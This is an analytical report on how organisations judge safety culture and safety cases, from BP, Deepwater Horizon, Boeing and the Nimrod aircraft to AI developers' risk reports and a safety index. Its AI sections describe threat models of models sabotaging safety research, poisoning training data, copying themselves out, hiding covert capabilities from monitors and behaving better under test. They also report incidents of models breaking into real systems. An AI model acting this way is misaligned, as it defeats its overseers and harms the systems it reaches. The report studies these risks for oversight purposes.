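The panel published its survey questions with its findings, and any company could have used the questions. *The impact of the BP baker report* reports responses from 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years later. They thought the findings applied to plants outside BP, but said few organisations had used the panel's survey. People who join such a list and answer its questionnaires are probably keener on safety than most, so use across the industry may have been even rarer.

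### Five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

Three years after the Baker report, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concludes that after Texas City, BP had developed a strong system for managing major risks but had not fully put it into practice at Macondo. The Baker panel had studied only refineries, and the promised refinery reforms did not protect workers on the rig.

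Transocean, which leased the Deepwater Horizon rig to BP, had commissioned a review of its own safety culture after four fatal accidents. Reviewers from Lloyd's Register, a risk management company, visited four rigs. Two reviewers were on the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March, where they held focus groups and interviewed at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman LLP's summary of reporting by The New York Times.

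The results were contradictory. The reviewers called the rig's safety culture "robust, largely fair, and inclusive" and reported that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, and that workers expected action on problems the rig's own managers could solve. But the trade publication Energy Voice, also relying on The New York Times, reported that about 54% of the rig's workers feared reprisals for reporting problems. The figure across all four rigs was 43%, so this fear was more common on the Deepwater Horizon than on the other three rigs combined.

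Both findings could be accurate if the crew trusted their supervisors on the rig but feared managers onshore. Workers did tell the reviewers that they had little influence over the company's higher levels. The findings may also differ because workers spoke more freely in private than in a focus group with their workmates. Either way, "robust" was a poor description of a rig where more than half the workers were afraid to report problems. That share was over twice the level at which the Baker panel said managers should pay particular attention.

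Workers also complained that drilling took priority over maintenance, Urbina (2010) reported in *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*. A separate equipment inspection supported their complaint, finding that important parts had not had a full inspection since 2000, although guidelines called for one every three to five years. Some of these parts were in the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency.

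Assessors can check what staff say about culture by comparing the workers' complaint with the dates of inspections, even though they cannot directly observe whether managers care more about drilling than safety. This is similar to the second measurement in Gujarat, except that here the first reading comes from a conversation.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the culture review missed the deeper problem because it relied on what the crew believed. The crew felt good about safety on the rig, but they were judging it by injuries that kept people off work, as BP's executives had done at Texas City. They also believed that Transocean's method for planning risky jobs was sound, but the investigators found that the company had not carried it out properly at Macondo.

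The summary of the review that the investigators quote is dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the blowout. Transocean's managers may have heard some of the findings earlier, but they had little time to respond, so it would be unfair to say that they ignored the review.

An earlier warning came from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator that inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009. It praised the company's training but also found an organisational culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to the safety magazine SHP. Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2010) reported that the warning came two months before the blowout. The inspectors did not predict the accident, since these were different rigs on the other side of the Atlantic, but they found a fear of blame that Lloyd's Register later found in the Gulf.

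Transocean interpreted the British report generously. In a statement quoted in Process Engineering's *Spotlight on safety*, it said the inspectors had confirmed its commitment to a culture "based on trust and respect". Most outsiders could not have disputed this when the company received the report, because the regulator had not published it. The public learned about the criticism only after someone leaked the report to a trade union. Lloyd's Register's work was also confidential, and became known through the press and the investigations after the disaster.

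Later assessments of the same disaster were mixed. The US Coast Guard concluded that Transocean had a "poor safety culture" (The Washington Post, *Poor Safety Practices Exacerbated BP Disaster, Coast Guard Says*, 2011). An expert whom BP commissioned for the court case concluded that BP had created a "well elaborated safety culture". The Chemical Safety Board objected that this expert had examined BP's policies and its efforts to learn from accidents, but not whether anyone had followed the risk policies at Macondo. Without checking this, an assessor can give almost any well-documented company a good report.

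### Comparing managers with other staff at Boeing

The US Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing in 2020, after fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, selected a panel of experts, who worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The panel had 24 members, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* presents their findings.

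The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had already carried out. They also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees, from production workers to a member of Boeing's board.

Interviewing people at every level let the experts compare managers' accounts with those of other staff. At Boeing, they found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Managers often know a safety system from its documentation, while the people who build aircraft know whether anyone uses it. Disagreement between the two groups is a strong sign that something is wrong, though agreement would not prove that the system works, since a company can coach everybody.

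They also found a clear case of decoupling at Boeing. The company's written safety procedures followed international standards, and the FAA had accepted its commercial aircraft division's safety management system in 2020. But the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees, and not all of them understood their own role in the system.

The most useful findings concerned Boeing employees who carry out certain safety checks on the FAA's behalf. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that these employees doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them, and the experts agreed that this had helped, but retaliation was still possible through decisions about pay and whom to furlough first. An outsider can verify this weakness by finding out who makes those decisions, without judging whether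 any manager intends to punish anyone.

Some employees said in their interviews that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some of the experts felt that staff treated the review as an audit. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report. They also prevented the experts from using research assistants, a serious handicap with thousands of pages to read.

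The review produced 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and gave Boeing six months to plan how to carry them out. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* quotes an official promise to make sure Boeing addressed them all.

A survey that Boeing ran in May 2024 supports the experts' findings. Only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards under schedule pressure, according to a memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The survey came three months after the experts made their recommendations, which was too soon to tell whether they would work. But Boeing did have evidence of the problem from its own staff, and the public learned of that evidence because the subcommittee had obtained company documents.

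### What a survey score can predict

These cases do not show how well survey scores predict accidents in general. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, which is negative if workplaces with better safety scores have fewer accidents. At −1, the scores would predict accident rates perfectly.

The table shows what different correlations would mean for an assessor who surveyed 100 plants and picked the 50 with the best scores. It assumes that scores and accident rates both follow a bell curve.

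| Correlation between scores and accidents | Variation in accident rates that scores account for | Of the 50 best-scoring plants, number in the safer half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 |
| −0.1 | 1% | 27 |
| −0.3 | 9% | 30 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 33 |
| −0.7 | 49% | 37 |

At a correlation of −0.3, a regulator that could visit only half of 100 plants would do better to choose the 50 with the lowest scores than to choose at random. But 20 of the 50 plants with the best scores would still be in the more dangerous half, so a good score would be a poor reason to leave a plant uninspected.

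A correlation can also arise because accidents affect the scores. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate their workplace as less safe. To find out whether surveys predict accidents, researchers need to collect the scores first and count the accidents afterwards.

A link between safety climate and minor injuries may be weak evidence about the risk of disasters. At Texas City, injuries were falling while leaks were rising, so a survey that perfectly predicted the injury rate would have added to the refinery managers' false comfort. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a fall in everyday complaints about its chatbot as evidence against a catastrophic failure.

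### Cases that became known through accidents

We know about the Telos and Lloyd's Register reports mainly because people died and investigators or journalists obtained the documents. If a consultancy warned another refinery in 2004, and the managers listened and avoided an accident, its report is probably still confidential. The known cases may therefore make companies look worse at acting on warnings than they generally are.

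False alarms are hidden for the same reason. If consultants find frightened workers and neglected equipment at most refineries, including those that run safely for decades, the Telos report was less impressive than it seems. There is some evidence that these problems are not so widespread. The Telos consultants described the fear at Texas City as exceptional in their experience, and the Baker panel judged some refineries much better than others. The panel's members knew about the explosion at Texas City, which may have affected their view of that refinery, but this cannot explain why they rated Toledo and Whiting below Cherry Point.

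The selection of cases is a much weaker defence for the strong form of the sceptics' claim, because one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, however people came to hear of it. If the strong form were right, Telos should not have been able to describe Texas City's culture so accurately two months before the explosion. Sceptics could correctly reply that the consultants only collected what the workers already knew, but an outsider can learn about a culture this way, and the executives who received the report had not acted on that knowledge before.

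The evidence better supports the weaker claim, that assessments as usually run do not reveal the culture. Lloyd's Register had evidence of fear on the Deepwater Horizon and still described the rig's culture as robust. Several of the better findings came from checking opinions against other evidence, such as inspection dates, pressure readings or the rules on who sets an employee's pay.

A fairer test of culture assessments would begin before anyone knew where accidents would happen. Researchers could survey a few hundred plants, withhold the results and count serious leaks over the next five years. Leaks are common enough to count (Texas City had 607 in one year) and more closely related to explosions than minor injuries are. If a survey found workers as frightened as those at Texas City, the researchers would face an awkward decision, because it would be wrong to withhold that result.

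## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI developers

The consultants at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon had to work out for themselves how dangerous each site was. A safety case instead requires the company to explain in writing why it thinks its system is safe. An outsider can then look for flaws in the argument.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe for long patrols over the sea. Sub-claims support the top claim, for example that leaking fuel cannot reach anything hot enough to ignite it. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as a drawing, a test result or an inspection of the pipes. The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that ground crews replace worn seals on time. If that assumption is false, the top claim can be false even if every test result is correct.

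Engineers also have to settle what the case covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that they first draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they cannot control. They then specify the conditions in which people will use the system. Tests in the North Atlantic, for instance, might reveal little about how the same aircraft copes with desert heat.

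British regulators have long required safety cases in nuclear power, and extended the requirement to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company writes the case because it knows its own plant best, and because working through the hazards should teach its managers things that a regulator's checklist would not. But the company also wants the case to reach a particular conclusion. Britain's armed forces adopted the system only in 2002, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec.

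### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in the air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official review of the accident. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

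The Nimrod had a safety case that should have identified this danger. The defence company BAE Systems wrote it with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and QinetiQ, another defence company, acted as independent adviser. They prepared it between 2001 and 2005, when the Nimrod had been in service for decades, and it cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Haddon-Cave review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

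The most damaging details concern BAE Systems' list of hazards. The company had left 40% of them "Open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups. The review also found that BAE Systems had miscategorised some of the risks it did assess.

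At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems misled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into thinking that it had finished the work properly and that they could sign it off. That explains part of the failure, but independent advisers are appointed because a company's account of its own work may be wrong. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. Two-fifths of the hazards were marked "Open", which a reader could have noticed without understanding fuel systems. The review therefore held QinetiQ partly responsible.

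The Nimrod case fits the sceptics' complaint that assessment produces paperwork. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to complete. But the case is evidence against the strong form of the sceptics' claim, because the documents contained the evidence that the analysis was unfinished, and an outsider who had every right to read them did not.

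The ministry got another chance in November 2004, when a duct of the kind covered by H73 ruptured on a different Nimrod, XV227. The review said this should have been a "wake up call". A safety case is supposed to change when new evidence arrives, and this evidence concerned the hazard that BAE Systems had left open.

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including a new approach to safety cases. According to Risktec, Haddon-Cave wanted "Risk Cases" that were short, easy to understand and written by the people who ran the system. A shorter document is easier to check, but shortening the Nimrod reports would not have helped an adviser who didn't open them.

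### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the safety-case format itself. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

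Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers are biased whether or not they write their reasoning down, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. They also recommend including the strongest objections in the case, alongside the responses to them.

Both sides can cite the Nimrod. The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway is the kind of confirmation bias Leveson describes. But much of the failure was simply unfinished work by BAE Systems, and an engineer asked to prove the aircraft dangerous could also have left the work on H73 half done. The defenders' reply works only if a critic reads the argument and gains something by finding fault with it.

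Accident statistics would be a better way to settle the matter, but they are hard to interpret. When Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire, it also moved supervision of the industry to a different regulator. The fire gave companies their own reasons to be careful. Any of these changes could have caused a later fall in accidents, so comparing the years before and after can't show whether safety cases helped. Staggering their introduction, as Norway did with its sepsis inspections, could separate the effects, but a government is unlikely to make half the platforms wait right after a disaster.

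It is therefore reasonable to think that safety cases help when someone competent challenges them, but this view rests mostly on plausible arguments about how people behave. The evidence from Gujarat's randomised audit reform is stronger.

### Safety cases come to AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems should write safety cases too, either voluntarily or because a government requires it. Companies quickly picked up the idea.

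Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first tried the safety-case approach on misalignment (roughly, an AI system pursuing aims or acting in ways its developers would reject). In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low "but not fully negligible". Two other Anthropic researchers and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report.

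The 60-page safety case took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025) in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Bowman also said that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it is too weak to do serious harm, and outsiders can test that by giving it difficult tasks. A developer with a stronger model has to argue that the model will not try to cause harm, or that staff and software would stop it if it tried. The second argument depends partly on what people at the company do every day.

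OpenAI followed in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

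Bu Shuqing's account for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists the main rules. The safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone other than the author then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff do not acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI said it was still putting these rules into practice.

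The dissent report is a sensible answer to Leveson because it gives one person the job of arguing that the system is unsafe, but that person works for OpenAI. Independence is not enough, since QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems and still missed the flaws in the Nimrod safety case. However, an employee who writes a damning report about a colleague's project may later face consequences at work that QinetiQ's staff would not have faced. The veto raises a similar doubt. If no reviewer has used it after two years, either every run was safe or nobody dared to use it, and a reader of the policy cannot tell which.

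The rules do require that auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. It also said that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could test that claim by timing it. It is much more difficult to measure how hard the dissenting author looked for flaws.

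### Doubts about the method

Some critics think AI safety cases have a deeper problem than who checks them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes the proposal that a developer must halt whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under great pressure to let development continue. He expects this to lead to "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

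Westover also objects that blocking dangerous releases comes too late, because a company can do harm without releasing anything, for instance if thieves steal its research. OpenAI's September rules partly address this, since they apply to training. They do not address his main objection, which OpenAI comes close to conceding in its remarks about rigour.

Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side. He argues that anyone who applies the usual methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. This is plausible even for the first step, defining the system's boundary and conditions of use. An aircraft's boundary is fairly obvious, but an AI agent can write new programs and hand work to other agents, and it is not clear whether these are part of the system. The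 conditions of use are just as hard to define for a product that people use for almost anything.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases and describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments. If Westover is right that auditors lack principled standards, a developer can defend almost any safety case, because nobody can agree on what would refute it.

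These objections are much stronger when a safety case is used to license a model than when it is used as a source of information. Even if the argument fails to prove a model safe, an outsider can learn from it what the developer is relying on. Anthropic's latest safety case is detailed enough for an outsider to try this.

### Anthropic's misalignment argument

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering events up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The assessment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

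The danger is that a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems deliberately tampers with those systems or with the organisation's decisions, making a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might do poor safety research on purpose, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself to computers the company does not control.

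Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts. One comes from misalignment it already knows about. The second comes from unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it would appear in a wide range of situations. The third comes from unknown misalignment that depends on context and appears only in narrow circumstances, which tests can easily miss. For each part, the calculation has the same form:

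risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic argues for eight claims, mostly about how large these terms are, without filling in numbers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the claims one by one. The table paraphrases them and adds this report's interpretation of the main kind of support each one needs.

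| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Model tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Model tests, and incidents that staff noticed |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Model tests and experience with earlier models |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | The same, with less confidence |
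| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Internal practice |
| 6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent such harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Internal practice |
| 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient | Judgement |
| 8. The risk that someone makes a model misaligned on purpose is low | Internal practice and judgement |

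Claim 1 matters most. A covert capability is an ability to evade Anthropic's oversight of its models, for example by planning something harmful without any sign of it in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are bad at this. But a model with strong covert capabilities might also hide them during the tests, and Anthropic lists being wrong about these capabilities among its concerns.

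Claims 3 and 4 depend on a similar inference. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment and believes it would have seen any that existed. As with a hospital's accreditation, the value of a clean result depends on how often the test would miss a real problem. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Anthropic thinks this only partly undermines its tests, while Mowshowitz suspects it undermines them more, especially if the model is dangerous.

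Other people with access to a model can at least repeat a test of it, but they need Anthropic's permission to do this for Model 2.

Claim 7 differs in kind from the others because no test can show that a list of dangers is complete. Anthropic's analysis excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz objects that the harm in OpenAI's recent security failures, which ended with its agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, was mostly incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A list of deliberate attacks would miss some of that harm.

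He also found a logical mistake. Anthropic said that it rated the total risk "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments would probably still justify "very low". But the total includes the risk in Claim 8, which Anthropic rates as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low".

### How doubt adds up

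An argument with many steps is weaker than its steps. Suppose that a top claim needs five sub-claims, that each is 95% likely to be true, and that they are independent, meaning that if one turned out to be false, the others would be no less likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

With eight such claims it would be 66%. To be 95% sure of all five claims, a reader would have to be about 99% sure of each. The 23% doubt in the five-claim example is the probability that at least one claim is wrong, not the probability of disaster, because a model can be harmless even if the developer's reasons for thinking so are wrong.

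This sum doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's eight claims, because some of them are backups for others. For example, if Claim 3 is false and a model is badly misaligned, Claim 6 still gives some hope that Anthropic would prevent the harm.

Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too. A model that can hide its intentions from testers can probably also hide them from the people and software that monitor its work.

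When claims share a weakness like this, the 77% figure is too pessimistic. If the five claims were always either all true or all false, the probability that all were true would be 95%. But a shared weakness also makes backup safeguards less effective. Suppose testing and monitoring each miss a dangerous model 5% of the time. Such a model gets past both in one case out of 400 if the failures are independent, but in one case out of 20 if the same hidden ability causes every failure.

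This is a reason for an outside assessor to spend more time on Claim 1 than on the other seven, and to value any safeguard that would still work if Claim 1 were false, such as denying a model access to the systems it could damage.

### What a reader has to take on trust

Claim 5 depends most on what happens inside the company, because only the first of its four steps is mainly about the model. Anthropic reasons that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to make several attempts, that some of these would happen where the company monitors its models, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then act in time.

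Anthropic uses AI models to read records of what its systems do for staff, and people review the most worrying cases. This monitoring covers much of the internal use but has gaps, which Anthropic discloses. A reader cannot check how large the gaps are, whether the monitoring was running on a given day or how quickly anyone looked at an alert. In one incident, Anthropic had no monitoring record to examine afterwards, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

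Two recent failures show that a company's description of its own safeguards can be sincere but wrong. The first involved filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these filters did not run on the work of Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The previous edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, during that period. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised one of that edition's ratings for weapons risk from very low to low. Readers of the February edition could not have known that the rating was too favourable, and Anthropic had not noticed the gap in its filtering either.

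The second failure bears directly on Claim 5. During cybersecurity tests that accidentally gave models access to the internet, Claude models broke into real systems. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company reported that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents make it harder to accept that Anthropic would notice a harmful action soon enough to stop it. They do not refute Claim 5, because they happened in tests and the claim is mainly about models that staff use for their work.

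Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing so much, including things that made it look bad. Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the report's arguments, came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, assuming it had not left out the worst. Readers have to make the same assumption. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. Claude reviewed the report instead and raised some criticisms, but it belongs to the family of models whose safety is in question.

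The review before internal deployment is even harder to judge from a document. Anthropic now reviews the risks before its staff start using a powerful new model, and at first it let them use Model 2 in a few places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Its evidence came largely from earlier versions of the model because the final one was too new.

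These are reasonable compromises if the people in the discussion were free to say no. If a manager had already promised the model to the research teams for Monday, the discussion would have been a formality, and Anthropic could have described it in the same words. An assessor inside the company could look up when staff got access to Model 2, compare that with the date of the decision, and ask anyone who raised doubts what happened next.

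## Rating AI developers from public documents and questionnaires

The easiest way to assess an AI developer from outside is to read what it publishes and send it questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers this way, without its assessors visiting the companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, updates the index twice a year and hopes that public comparison will push companies towards higher standards.

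### How the index works

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (published policies for handling dangerous models), existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, and some from benchmark results and press reports. The staff also send each company a survey of about 35 questions, mostly multiple choice, on matters that companies rarely make public.

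Seven outside experts, all volunteers, read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, so one may care most about retaliation cases and another about the wording of a policy. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Individual grades stay confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

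This method has changed little since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered seven companies and 33 indicators. The table gives the July 2026 results and the institute's separate score for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
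| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more information to give credit for. The ranking does not show how much each explanation contributes.

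The letter grades also make some small differences look large. Moving up one step in one domain, say from D to D+, adds 0.3 to that domain's score and 0.05 to the overall score. One such step would have lifted xAI's overall score from 0.65 to 0.70, the threshold for a D−. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company answers the institute's own survey, which xAI had done in both 2025 editions. The gap of 1.34 points between Anthropic and Meta is far too wide for one such step to explain.

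The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that looking for documented practices may undervalue safety culture. The assumption of truthfulness is generous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, states that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

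### Whistleblowing policies and whistleblowers

For whistleblowing, the institute examines whether a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Its staff score the policy's quality on 29 items drawn largely from international standards, such as whether employees can report anonymously. They give an item zero if they find no information about it.

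Meta shows why the institute needs to look at conduct as well as policy. Its policy scored 4.7, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7. But Meta went to arbitration to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach of the ruling. The experts counted this against Meta when they gave it a D+ for governance.

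However, this check works only when a dispute becomes public. An engineer who keeps quiet after seeing a colleague lose a promotion leaves nothing for the institute to find. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation, and some of the experts concluded there was little to evaluate.

All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Some may collect such figures without publishing them. Assessors would learn more about internal safety practice from these figures than from the wording of a policy. Publishing them is feasible, as the institute notes that large companies such as Microsoft and Siemens release annual whistleblowing statistics.

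There is a little evidence on whether the index changes what companies publish. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. A year later, Anthropic was the only one of those four that had. It had already said that it expected to share more soon, according to survey answers reproduced in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The index may have helped, but a new Californian law on whistleblowing at AI developers could also have prompted the change. OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists revealed its very restrictive non-disparagement clauses. None of this shows that staff at any of these companies now find it easier to raise a concern.

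### The missing staff surveys

An anonymous staff survey would be a more direct way to find out. The Future of Life Institute considers it best practice for a company to have at least one survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute looked for such surveys, but its evidence on the nine companies, which runs to June 2026, includes none, so its experts had none to consider. The institute may have missed one, and companies may run surveys privately, as Boeing did.

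The 70% standard is also too lenient. A company could meet it with 30% of its staff afraid to speak up, while the panel that studied BP's refineries thought managers should pay special attention once negative answers passed 25%.

A company-wide average could hide a serious problem even if it were well above 70%. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, and 50 of them test models for dangerous behaviour. If all 50 were afraid to report what they found and nobody else was, 97.5% of staff would still say they felt safe. A useful survey would report the testers' answers separately, and a group of 50 is large enough to do that without identifying anyone.

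### Testing models before staff use them

The institute also asks in its survey whether outside testers finished their work before or after a company gave many of its teams access to a new model. The order matters because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) reports that OpenAI, when asked whether it tests models before or after deploying them internally, answered "after", as it had in the previous edition. This answer is fairly credible because it makes OpenAI look worse. The July 2026 survey also records a "before" from another company, although the institute's main text describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing. A "before" is weaker evidence because readers have no dates of internal access to compare with the testing dates.

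Candid answers can hurt a company in a survey like this. The institute told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier, while companies that skipped the question avoided that criticism. The criticism probably did OpenAI little harm, though, since the institute still ranked it first for risk assessment.

The comments that companies add to their answers can be more informative than the boxes they tick. Google DeepMind ticked a box saying it had described all changes made to its latest flagship model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after the final safety tests. In its comment, it said that the summary published with the model had left out some very minor changes, and it pointed to the fuller report on an earlier model instead. In the Future of Life Institute's published 2025 survey, Zhipu AI ticked "yes" to having commissioned outside tests, and then wrote that it intended to share its model with organisations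 it preferred not to name. In 2026 the company, now called Z.ai, answered "no".

Companies can also give wrong answers in good faith. Before Anthropic noticed the gap in its bioweapon filters, it would probably have said on a questionnaire that they were working, and a more precise question would not have helped.

### Promises that companies withdrew

The index works best when it assesses what companies say in public documents. Google DeepMind's first safety framework said the company would pause development or deployment in certain dangerous circumstances. The second version said only that its response might involve a pause, and the third dropped the commitment. Anyone can check this by reading the three documents, but few people would do so without prompting.

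The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with this finding, so the index gave the public true and important information. It is unknown whether the publicity will make any company restore its pledge.

The experts still gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, because its framework remained the most detailed. That is a defensible judgement of the document, but it also shows how public scoring can reward a company more for having a policy than for following it. Writing a whistleblowing policy, for example, is easier than teaching managers to welcome bad news. All three leading companies received their best grade for information sharing, and a company that wanted to raise its score quickly would do well to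 start there.

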